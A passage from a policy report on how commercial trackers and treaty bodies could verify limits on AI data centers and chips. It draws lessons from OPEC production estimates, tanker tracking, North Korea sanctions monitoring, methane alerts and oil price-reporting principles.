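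The consultants' figure has some independent support. In February 2026 the IEA had estimated Iraq's sustainable capacity at 4.87 million barrels a day, only 30,000 below their figure. But Iraq could gain from a higher number whether or not the lower one was correct, and the group needed Iraq's agreement.

The substitute that OPEC+ chose would understate Iran's capacity. Sanctions kept the consultants out, so OPEC+ planned to use the secondary sources' average of Iranian production from August to October 2026 as the country's capacity. A US blockade then cut Iran's output to just over 2 million barrels a day in August, compared with about 3.2 million in February. The formula would leave out wells that Iran had shut because it couldn't sell the oil. A verifier would make the same mistake if it estimated a data center's capacity from its electricity use during a month when half the chips were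 idle.

### How tanker trackers follow a cargo

Sanctions enforcement depends more heavily on tracking ships, because the seller and the buyer may both try to hide the trade. Large ships on international voyages must carry a transponder for the Automatic Identification System (AIS), which broadcasts their identity, position, course and speed. Trackers use these signals to see which ports a tanker has visited, then check the signals against port records, satellite images and information from shipping contacts.

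AIS doesn't report how much oil is on board. The crew can enter the ship's draft (the depth of its hull below the waterline), and software can calculate the load from that. If the draft is missing, trackers usually assume a standard cargo of 2 million barrels for a very large crude carrier, 1 million for the next class down and 600,000 to 650,000 for the class below that. To estimate how much oil is in storage, they measure the shadow inside tanks whose lids float on the oil. The less oil there is, the lower the lid sits and the longer the shadow the tank's wall casts on it.

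Mollet and Al Muhanna list many ways this can go wrong. Crews may not update the ship's reported draft after loading, or may enter a point on the route, such as Suez, as the destination. A tanker may load at ports in two countries or carry condensate that the tracker counts as crude. Clouds delay the images, and satellites can't see underground storage. Ships avoiding sanctions also turn off their transponders. Iranian tankers often did this, and even when they were broadcasting, receivers on the Arab side of the Gulf sometimes missed them.

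Missing a few ships can change an export estimate considerably. One missed supertanker carrying 2 million barrels lowers a monthly estimate by about 67,000 barrels a day. In June 2025, Argus put Iran's production at 3.37 million barrels a day, while OPEC's average was 3.24 million, according to IENE's *OPEC Crude Oil Production up by 220,000 Barrels per Day* (2025). Over the month, the difference was 3.9 million barrels, about the capacity of two supertankers. Missed ships may not be the cause, since both figures also include oil that Iran used or stored.

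The two estimates were much closer on the change from the previous month. Argus estimated that Iranian output fell by 50,000 barrels a day, and OPEC's average showed a fall of 62,000. An estimator that misjudges domestic use by the same amount every month will get the level wrong but the trend right. The same may be true of a tracker that uses the wrong cooling overhead for a data center, so a commitment not to expand a site might be easier to check than a limit on its size.

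Mollet and Al Muhanna concluded in 2018 that ship tracking was too unreliable to replace the secondary sources' other methods. By 2025 OPEC trusted it enough to add Kpler, which is best known for tracking cargoes at sea, as a secondary source. Ship tracking has since quickly become less accurate because of the war with Iran. Many tankers now cross the Strait of Hormuz, the only sea route out of the Gulf, without broadcasting their position, and some transfer their oil to other ships in the Gulf of Oman.

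*OPEC+ Data Deck (November 2026)* (Johnston, 2026) estimated from visible oil movements that Middle Eastern production was 3 to 4 million barrels a day below its prewar level. Johnston warned readers to treat recent estimates of the loss as an upper limit, because trackers often discover some of the cargoes later. Early estimates of the loss are therefore likely to be too high. A sanctions official who wants to show that exports have fallen should wait for the revisions, but doesn't need to wait to show a violation if the cargoes already counted are more than the limit allows.

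### North Korea and the loss of the UN panel

The UN Security Council created a panel of experts in 2009 to investigate violations of its sanctions on North Korea. In 2017 the council limited the country's imports of refined oil products to 500,000 barrels a year. North Korea evaded the limit partly by moving fuel between ships at sea, often with their transponders off.

Satellite images can show two tankers side by side or a tanker at a fuel terminal, but analysts again have to assume the quantity of fuel. In July 2018 the United States told the council's sanctions committee that North Korean tankers had made 89 deliveries in the first five months of the year. The tankers had delivered slightly more than the annual limit if they were about a third full, and almost three times as much if they were nearly full. The United States asked the committee to stop further shipments for the rest of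 the year.

Giving a range was a sensible response to the missing information, because even the low assumption implied a violation. But the committee decides by consensus, and Russia and China blocked the request, saying they needed more details. They could dispute whether each port visit was a delivery, and the committee had no inspectors in North Korea to settle the question.

In March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the panel's mandate, which ended on April 30. Thirteen of the council's 15 members voted to continue it, and China abstained. Russia's ambassador complained that the panel repeated biased information and relied on newspaper headlines and poor-quality images. Some of the panel's evidence did come from public sources of uneven quality. But the panel had also been investigating reports that North Korea was sending arms to Russia, which gave Russia a strong interest in closing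 it regardless of the quality of its evidence.

In October 2024, eleven countries, including the United States, South Korea and Japan, set up the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team as a replacement. Its first report, in May 2025, covered military cooperation between North Korea and Russia and combined information from governments with research by non-profit groups. One of these groups, the Open Source Centre in Britain, had used satellite images to count 43 visits by North Korean tankers to a Russian oil terminal over about eight months of 2024. It estimated that they had collected more than a million barrels. That is at least twice the annual limit, so the shipments would have exceeded the limit even if the estimate was somewhat too high.

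The new team can publish such findings without Russian or Chinese consent. But all its members already support strict enforcement, and Russia rejects the team as illegitimate because the Security Council didn't create it. The old panel's reports were harder to dismiss because Russia and China had helped choose its experts and had voted for its mandate year after year.

National courts can still impose penalties. In 2021 an American judge ordered the forfeiture of the *Courageous*, a tanker that had delivered fuel to North Korea. The ship had stopped broadcasting its position for several months in 2019, but satellite images showed it transferring oil to a North Korean vessel. Prosecutors also had evidence of payments through American banks, which linked the ship's owner to the voyage and brought the case under American law.

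## How a treaty body or regulator could use commercial trackers

The prosecutors in the *Courageous* case had payment records and a court as well as satellite images. A tracker that finds a suspicious data center can supply images and perhaps some documents. A treaty body or regulator would still have to test this evidence, question the owner and decide whether anyone had broken a rule.

### From a sighting to a finding

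Suppose a treaty requires countries to declare every data center with more than 50 MW of IT power. A tracker reports a building of about 120 MW that one country has not declared. Staff at the treaty body could handle the report in six steps:

1. Record the evidence. They save the original images, documents and calculations, with dates, and note who supplied each item.
2. Check the declarations. The country may have listed the building under another owner's name or as part of a neighboring campus.
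3. Look for a source that doesn't share the tracker's data. Utility records would help more than another analyst's reading of the same photograph.
4. Ask the country to explain, in private and by a fixed date.
5. Refer the site for inspection if the country doesn't answer or its answer is unconvincing.
6. Decide what to publish and what to withhold. The treaty body should make this decision, not the tracker.

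An error in the size estimate is unlikely to matter here. Even if the estimate is too high by a factor of 1.4, the building would still have about 86 MW, well above the limit. If the tracker had reported 55 MW, staff would need better measurements.

The United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) already runs a similar procedure for methane leaks, the Methane Alert and Response System (MARS). According to UNEP's *MARS frequently asked questions*, analysts use satellites with a wide view to find areas with high methane levels, then use sharper images to trace the gas. They alert the government, and sometimes the operator, only once they can locate the leak at a particular facility.

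The IEA's *Responding to Satellite Notifications from the Methane Alert and Response System* suggests that governments receiving these alerts deal with the most urgent leaks within 30 days and the least urgent within 90. Within that time, the operator would have 10 to 30 days to find the source and reply, and officials would have the same amount of time to check the reply.

Most MARS alerts still go unanswered. UN News (2025) reported that the share leading to action rose from 1 percent to 12 percent in a year, but UNEP (2026) put the response rate at only 13 percent the following June. By then MARS had sent more than 5,000 alerts to 33 countries and confirmed over 40 fixes, including the repair of a decades-old leak in Algeria. Ten countries had answered at least 80 percent of their alerts, so the low overall rate probably has more to do with governments than with image quality.

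The IEA recommends giving officials clear legal authority to make operators respond. An AI treaty could also make it a violation to miss the deadline for an explanation. Otherwise a country with something to hide could ignore the request.

Asking a country for an explanation also warns it that someone is suspicious. This hardly matters for a 120 MW building, but a smuggler could empty a small warehouse of chips within hours. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would require a country to admit inspectors within 24 hours of a decision to inspect. It would also let other parties watch the site during that time and inspect people and vehicles leaving it.

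However, the draft requires consensus on its Executive Council before any such inspection. The council's first members would be the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own data centers. It would be safer to let inspections go ahead unless a large majority of members voted to stop them.

In the example of the 120 MW building, inspectors could look at the transformers and server racks to establish what the building was and how much power it could use. They wouldn't need to see anyone's code. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) recommends inspecting only the largest clusters of chips and designing the visits to protect trade secrets.

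Settling a dispute about what the chips had computed would require more access. In *AI Verification*, Harack (2026) suggests that both sides agree on a program that checks private data and reveals only the result. The nonprofit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic have demonstrated a version of this. Harack thinks current technology is probably good enough for commercial models but might not withstand a determined attack by the United States or China.

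If the evidence is still ambiguous, Baker and colleagues suggest examining the suspicious site more intensively and then asking for more intrusive access. In an extreme case, the verifier could demand that the country turn off some of its chips during the investigation, which would be expensive if the suspicion were wrong. They also suggest partial penalties for ambiguous violations. Without these, a country could commit many small violations, each too doubtful to punish.

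UNEP planned to publish its methane data 45 to 75 days after detecting a leak. A treaty body could wait a similar time before publishing, so that a country could explain privately but could not keep the matter secret indefinitely. It could also publish how many questions each country had failed to answer, but not the locations involved.

### What one flag proves

Even a fairly accurate tracker will mostly flag innocent sites if violations are rare. Suppose there are 2,000 candidate sites and 1 percent of them, or 20, violate the treaty. A tracker flags 90 percent of the violations and 5 percent of the innocent sites. It therefore flags 18 violations and 99 innocent sites, so the chance that a flagged site is a violation is only

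18 ÷ (18 + 99) ≈ 15%.

If a second tracker were equally accurate and its errors were independent of the first's, it would also flag about 16 of the 18 violations but only about 5 of the 99 innocent sites. The chance that a site flagged by both is a violation would rise to about 77 percent. If the second tracker examined a site the first had flagged and did not flag it, the chance would fall to about 2 percent.

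A second tracker that uses the same images as the first adds much less than an independent one, because a misleading photograph is likely to mislead both. Suppose it agrees with 98 percent of the first tracker's correct flags and 80 percent of its false ones. Both would then flag about 18 violations and 79 compliant sites, and the chance that a flagged site is a violation would rise only from 15 to 18 percent. If the second tracker copied every flag, the chance would stay at 15 percent.

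The result also depends heavily on how common violations are:

| Share of candidate sites that are violations | Chance after one flag | Chance after two independent flags |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.1% | 2% | 24% |
| 1% | 15% | 77% |
| 10% | 67% | 97% |

Staff should check the declarations early, because violations are probably much more common among large sites missing from a declaration than among all data centers. A flag on an undeclared site is therefore more likely to indicate a real violation. Nobody will know how common violations are when a treaty begins, so the treaty body would have to start with a guess and revise it as inspectors reported what they found.

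Inspectors would find more violations per visit if they acted only on sites that two trackers had flagged independently. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues allows at most 20 challenge inspections a year in each country. If all 2,000 sites were in one country, 20 inspections chosen at random from the sites with one flag would find about three violations, while 20 chosen from the sites with two flags would find about 15. But only 81 percent of violations would be flagged by both trackers, so inspectors should keep a few visits for sites with one flag and other worrying evidence, such as a tip from an employee.

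### Three roles for trackers

A government could read trackers' reports informally, a treaty body could hire a tracker, or the treaty could appoint several trackers to a panel whose combined estimate has official status. The table shows one way to arrange each role.

| Question | Informal input | Contracted supplier | Named panel member |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the firms? | Each government | The treaty body, after open bidding | The treaty's parties, for fixed terms |
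| Who pays? | Subscribers or donors | The treaty body | All parties, through a common fund |
| Who sees the raw data? | Usually only the firm | The treaty body's analysts and auditors | A small technical staff and auditors |
| Who is liable for errors? | The firm for what it publishes; the government for its own accusations | The contract divides liability | The treaty protects honest estimates but not concealed conflicts |
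| What if estimates disagree? | Each government decides which to believe | The treaty body orders another estimate or an inspection | A rule fixed in advance combines them |

Informal input from commercial trackers is the easiest arrangement to start because it needs no treaty. The researchers who found China's missile silos provided this kind of input. But each government can choose the tracker whose findings it prefers, and an accused country has no right to see the evidence.

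A contract with a market intelligence firm would let the treaty body see the firm's original images and notes. It could also require the firm to preserve its evidence and explain its work to an accused country. The treaty body shouldn't depend on one supplier, though, because that firm might raise its prices or lose access to images. Before choosing any supplier, the treaty body would need to check the firm's customers, owners and past errors.

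A US program for methane leaks is a middle option between informal input and a contract. Under the Super Emitter Program, outside groups can apply to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) for certification to report large leaks they detect with approved satellites, aircraft or other equipment. They must submit a report within 15 days, according to the EPA. The operator then has 15 days to investigate and reply, and the agency publishes only data it considers reasonably complete and accurate. The EPA therefore controls which groups can send official notifications and what becomes public, without having to find every leak itself.

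Trihydro's *EPA extends deadlines for emissions reduction rules* reports that the EPA has postponed the program to January 22, 2027, so there is still little evidence about how well it works. An AI regulator could certify trackers in the same way and guarantee a response to their reports.

A panel of trackers is best suited to estimating quantities that nobody can measure directly, such as a country's total number of AI chips. It is less useful for deciding whether a particular building exists. If three trackers report a data center and two don't, averaging their answers won't help, but someone can visit the site to check.

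Firms on the panel would need legal protection, because an AI company could otherwise drive one out with an expensive lawsuit. A firm should lose that protection if it hides a conflict of interest or secretly alters its data. Its contract could make it pay for careless errors and make the treaty body responsible for any accusation based on the firm's work.

### Choosing a mean, a median or a range

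A panel can report the mean, the median or the full range of its members' estimates. The choice matters most when one member is wrong on purpose. Suppose a company has promised to keep a campus below 500 MW of IT power, and five trackers estimate its size. Under pressure from the company, one tracker then lowers its estimate from 560 to 300 MW.

| Panel | Estimates (MW) | Mean | Median | Range |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
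| Five honest trackers | 520, 530, 540, 550, 560 | 540 | 540 | 520–560 |
| One captured tracker | 300, 520, 530, 540, 550 | 488 | 530 | 300–550 |

One captured tracker lowers the mean enough to make the company appear compliant. The median falls by only 10 MW and still shows a violation. The range shows that something odd has happened, but it now includes figures below 500 MW, so the company could claim that the evidence is inconclusive.

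The median has drawbacks too. If all five trackers are honest and their errors are independent and follow a bell curve, the median's typical error is about 20 percent larger than the mean's. Using the median can also exclude the only correct estimate. If four trackers count only the outdoor cooling units and estimate 480 MW, while the fifth finds more cooling indoors and estimates 700 MW, the median is 480 MW.

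A reasonable rule would be to use the median as the official estimate, publish every firm's figure, and require a technical review when one differs greatly from the rest. Reviewers should compare the firms' evidence, not press the outlier to move closer to the others. No formula can protect the panel if three of its five firms are captured or if all five make the same mistake. The parties would also need to agree on a fixed definition of each quantity, because OPEC's experience shows that changing what estimators count can move every estimate at once.

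Panel members should submit sealed estimates before seeing one another's figures, to avoid the echo chamber among OPEC's estimators. Mollet and Al Muhanna note that OPEC deliberately balanced the types of organization it used. An AI panel could likewise combine commercial trackers with a university group and a public institute. No party should be able to remove a member on its own, and members' terms should end in different years so that nobody can replace the whole panel at once.

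### What the oil price principles achieved

Price reporting agencies, such as Platts and Argus, estimate the market price of oil from trades and offers that companies choose to report. Many financial contracts depend on these prices, so a trader may profit by reporting selectively. In 2011 the G20 asked the International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO), an association of financial regulators, to recommend improvements. IOSCO published its *Principles for Oil Price Reporting Agencies* in 2012.

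The agencies must publish their methods, including the rules for using judgment and excluding data. They must record which data they used, what judgments they made and who made them, and keep the records for five years. Under a similar rule, App Annie's engineers would have had to document every estimate they changed by hand.

The principles also require agencies to explain what they do when a few companies supply much of the data behind a price. A data center tracker could label any estimate that came mostly from the site's owner. Agencies must separate price reporting from any business that conflicts with it and stop employees' personal interests from influencing their work. A tracker could separate the staff who estimate a hyperscaler's sites from those who sell subscriptions to that company.

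Customers can complain about an estimate and must be able to take the complaint to an independent third party within six months of making it. An outside auditor reviews each agency every year, and the agency publishes the results.

The principles are voluntary, but if a price agency doesn't follow them, regulators can refuse to allow trading in contracts that depend on its prices. A treaty body would have similar leverage if it accepted estimates only from audited trackers. Some critics wanted direct regulation instead. The price agencies "should be regulated, because it's too important not to be", the consultant Liz Bossley said in *Oil price reporting agencies' principles won't deter manipulation, say critics*.

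Three years later, IOSCO's *Implementation of the Principles for Oil Price Reporting Agencies* (2015) found that the four main agencies had made real changes, adding staff training, electronic records of excluded data, and monitoring of messages between employees and the companies that supplied data. Auditors concluded that all four had described their compliance fairly.

The effect on the prices themselves is less clear. In a survey with more than 50 responses, most companies said the agencies had improved how they dealt with the market. But of the companies with earlier concerns about the prices, 55 percent said the changes had not addressed those concerns, though most of the concerns were mild. Platts' and Argus's estimates moved closer together after the reforms, which may or may not mean that both became more accurate.

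None of the agencies had sent a complaint to an independent third party. Their customers may have been satisfied, but each agency appoints the third party itself, and one respondent criticized the complaints process for lacking independence. A treaty body should choose the person who hears complaints about trackers.

The agencies said the benefits outweighed the costs but asked for audits every two years instead of every year. Audits could be a heavier burden for a small tracker such as Cleanview, and a treaty body might have to pay for them to avoid relying only on large firms.

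The principles have lasted and spread beyond oil. In Expana's *Policies, processes and control activities relating to selected price assessments* (2025), the accounting firm BDO reviews the company, which reports food prices. But such an audit only checks whether a firm follows its own method. A tracker could pass with a bad cooling model that it documented perfectly, so a treaty body would also need to compare the tracker's past estimates with the true capacity of sites.

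### Adapting anti-money-laundering monitoring

Banks have to identify their customers and report suspicious payments to a government office, which combines reports from many banks and refers promising cases to investigators. An informal proposal would adapt this anti-money-laundering approach to AI by linking company registries, server imports, building permits, electricity and water use, job advertisements and satellite images. Analysts would search the linked records for signs of hidden data centers and training runs.

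Combining purchase records with company registries could reveal some violations that no single record would show. Under the draft treaty's limit of 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities, 50 companies could each buy 16 H100s without attracting attention. If a registry showed that all 50 had the same director, an investigator could ask whether someone was assembling 800 H100s at one site. At 50 percent utilization, those chips could reach the treaty's 10^24 FLOP threshold for banned training in about four weeks using 16-bit numbers, or about two weeks using 8-bit numbers.

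Analysts risk counting the same fact several times. Suppose five warning signs are each twice as common at violating sites as at innocent ones. If the signs are independent, finding all five raises the chance of a violation from 1 percent to about 24 percent. But permits, power use, water use, job advertisements and new buildings may all appear simply because someone is building a large data center. If the five signs together provide only as much evidence as one, the chance rises to about 2 percent.

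The proposal would differ from bank monitoring mainly in using only open sources. Banks can see their customers' payments and must legally report suspicious ones. To get similar evidence about AI, a government would have to require reports from chip sellers, cloud companies and perhaps utilities. A cloud company, for example, knows who rents its chips. But companies that feared penalties might report every unusual customer, giving investigators many more innocent cases to examine.

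Reports of suspicious activity would be more useful if companies also had to declare large training runs. The EU's AI Act already treats models trained with more than about 10^25 FLOP as a possible systemic risk and requires their developers to notify the EU's AI Office. An investigator could compare those notifications with cloud rentals and chip purchases. A large rental with no matching notification wouldn't prove a violation, since the customer might be running existing models, but it would be a good reason to question the customer.

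### Objections about security and authority

Public maps of data centers could help people attack or spy on them. As Harack notes, states fear that rivals will exploit weaknesses in their systems, and companies fear losing commercial secrets. A government with its own satellites would learn little from most of these maps, but a small group of saboteurs could learn more, because a tracker may combine scattered permits and photographs into one record that shows which substation powers each building.

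This is a good argument for limiting what a treaty body publishes, but not for stopping it from collecting the data. The body could publish national totals and keep detailed site plans for its own staff and the parties' experts. Baker and colleagues suggest a similar compromise for verification methods, with some technical details open to public testing and others secret. Outside researchers couldn't check whatever is kept secret, so an independent auditor should have access to it.

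The treaty body couldn't make a commercial tracker keep the same details secret unless the firm had agreed to. A government could ask the firm to withhold them, but it might use such a request to hide a violation. The dispute over Planet's images of the Middle East illustrates this risk. The treaty could require governments to register these requests with the treaty body and justify them again after a fixed period. Meanwhile, the treaty body would still receive the images.

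Private firms have no authority to accuse states, so a tracker should report what it observed and leave the treaty body to decide what that means. The IAEA treats outside information this way. After criticism of the agency's response to documents Israel had presented about Iran, its director general, Yukiya Amano, said the agency took no information at face value and made its own assessment, according to the journal Russia in Global Affairs.

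An accused country may still distrust the process if most trackers come from a rival. American firms produce much of the public evidence about Chinese data centers, and China could reasonably ask who had checked it. Baker and colleagues think states would trust an international verifier more easily than they would trust a rival, but it would take longer to set up and would lack a major power's intelligence services. As a compromise, they suggest a national verification office could hire citizens of other countries to conduct interviews. A treaty body could also let each side choose some of the analysts who review a tracker's evidence, as long as neither side could dismiss the other's analysts.
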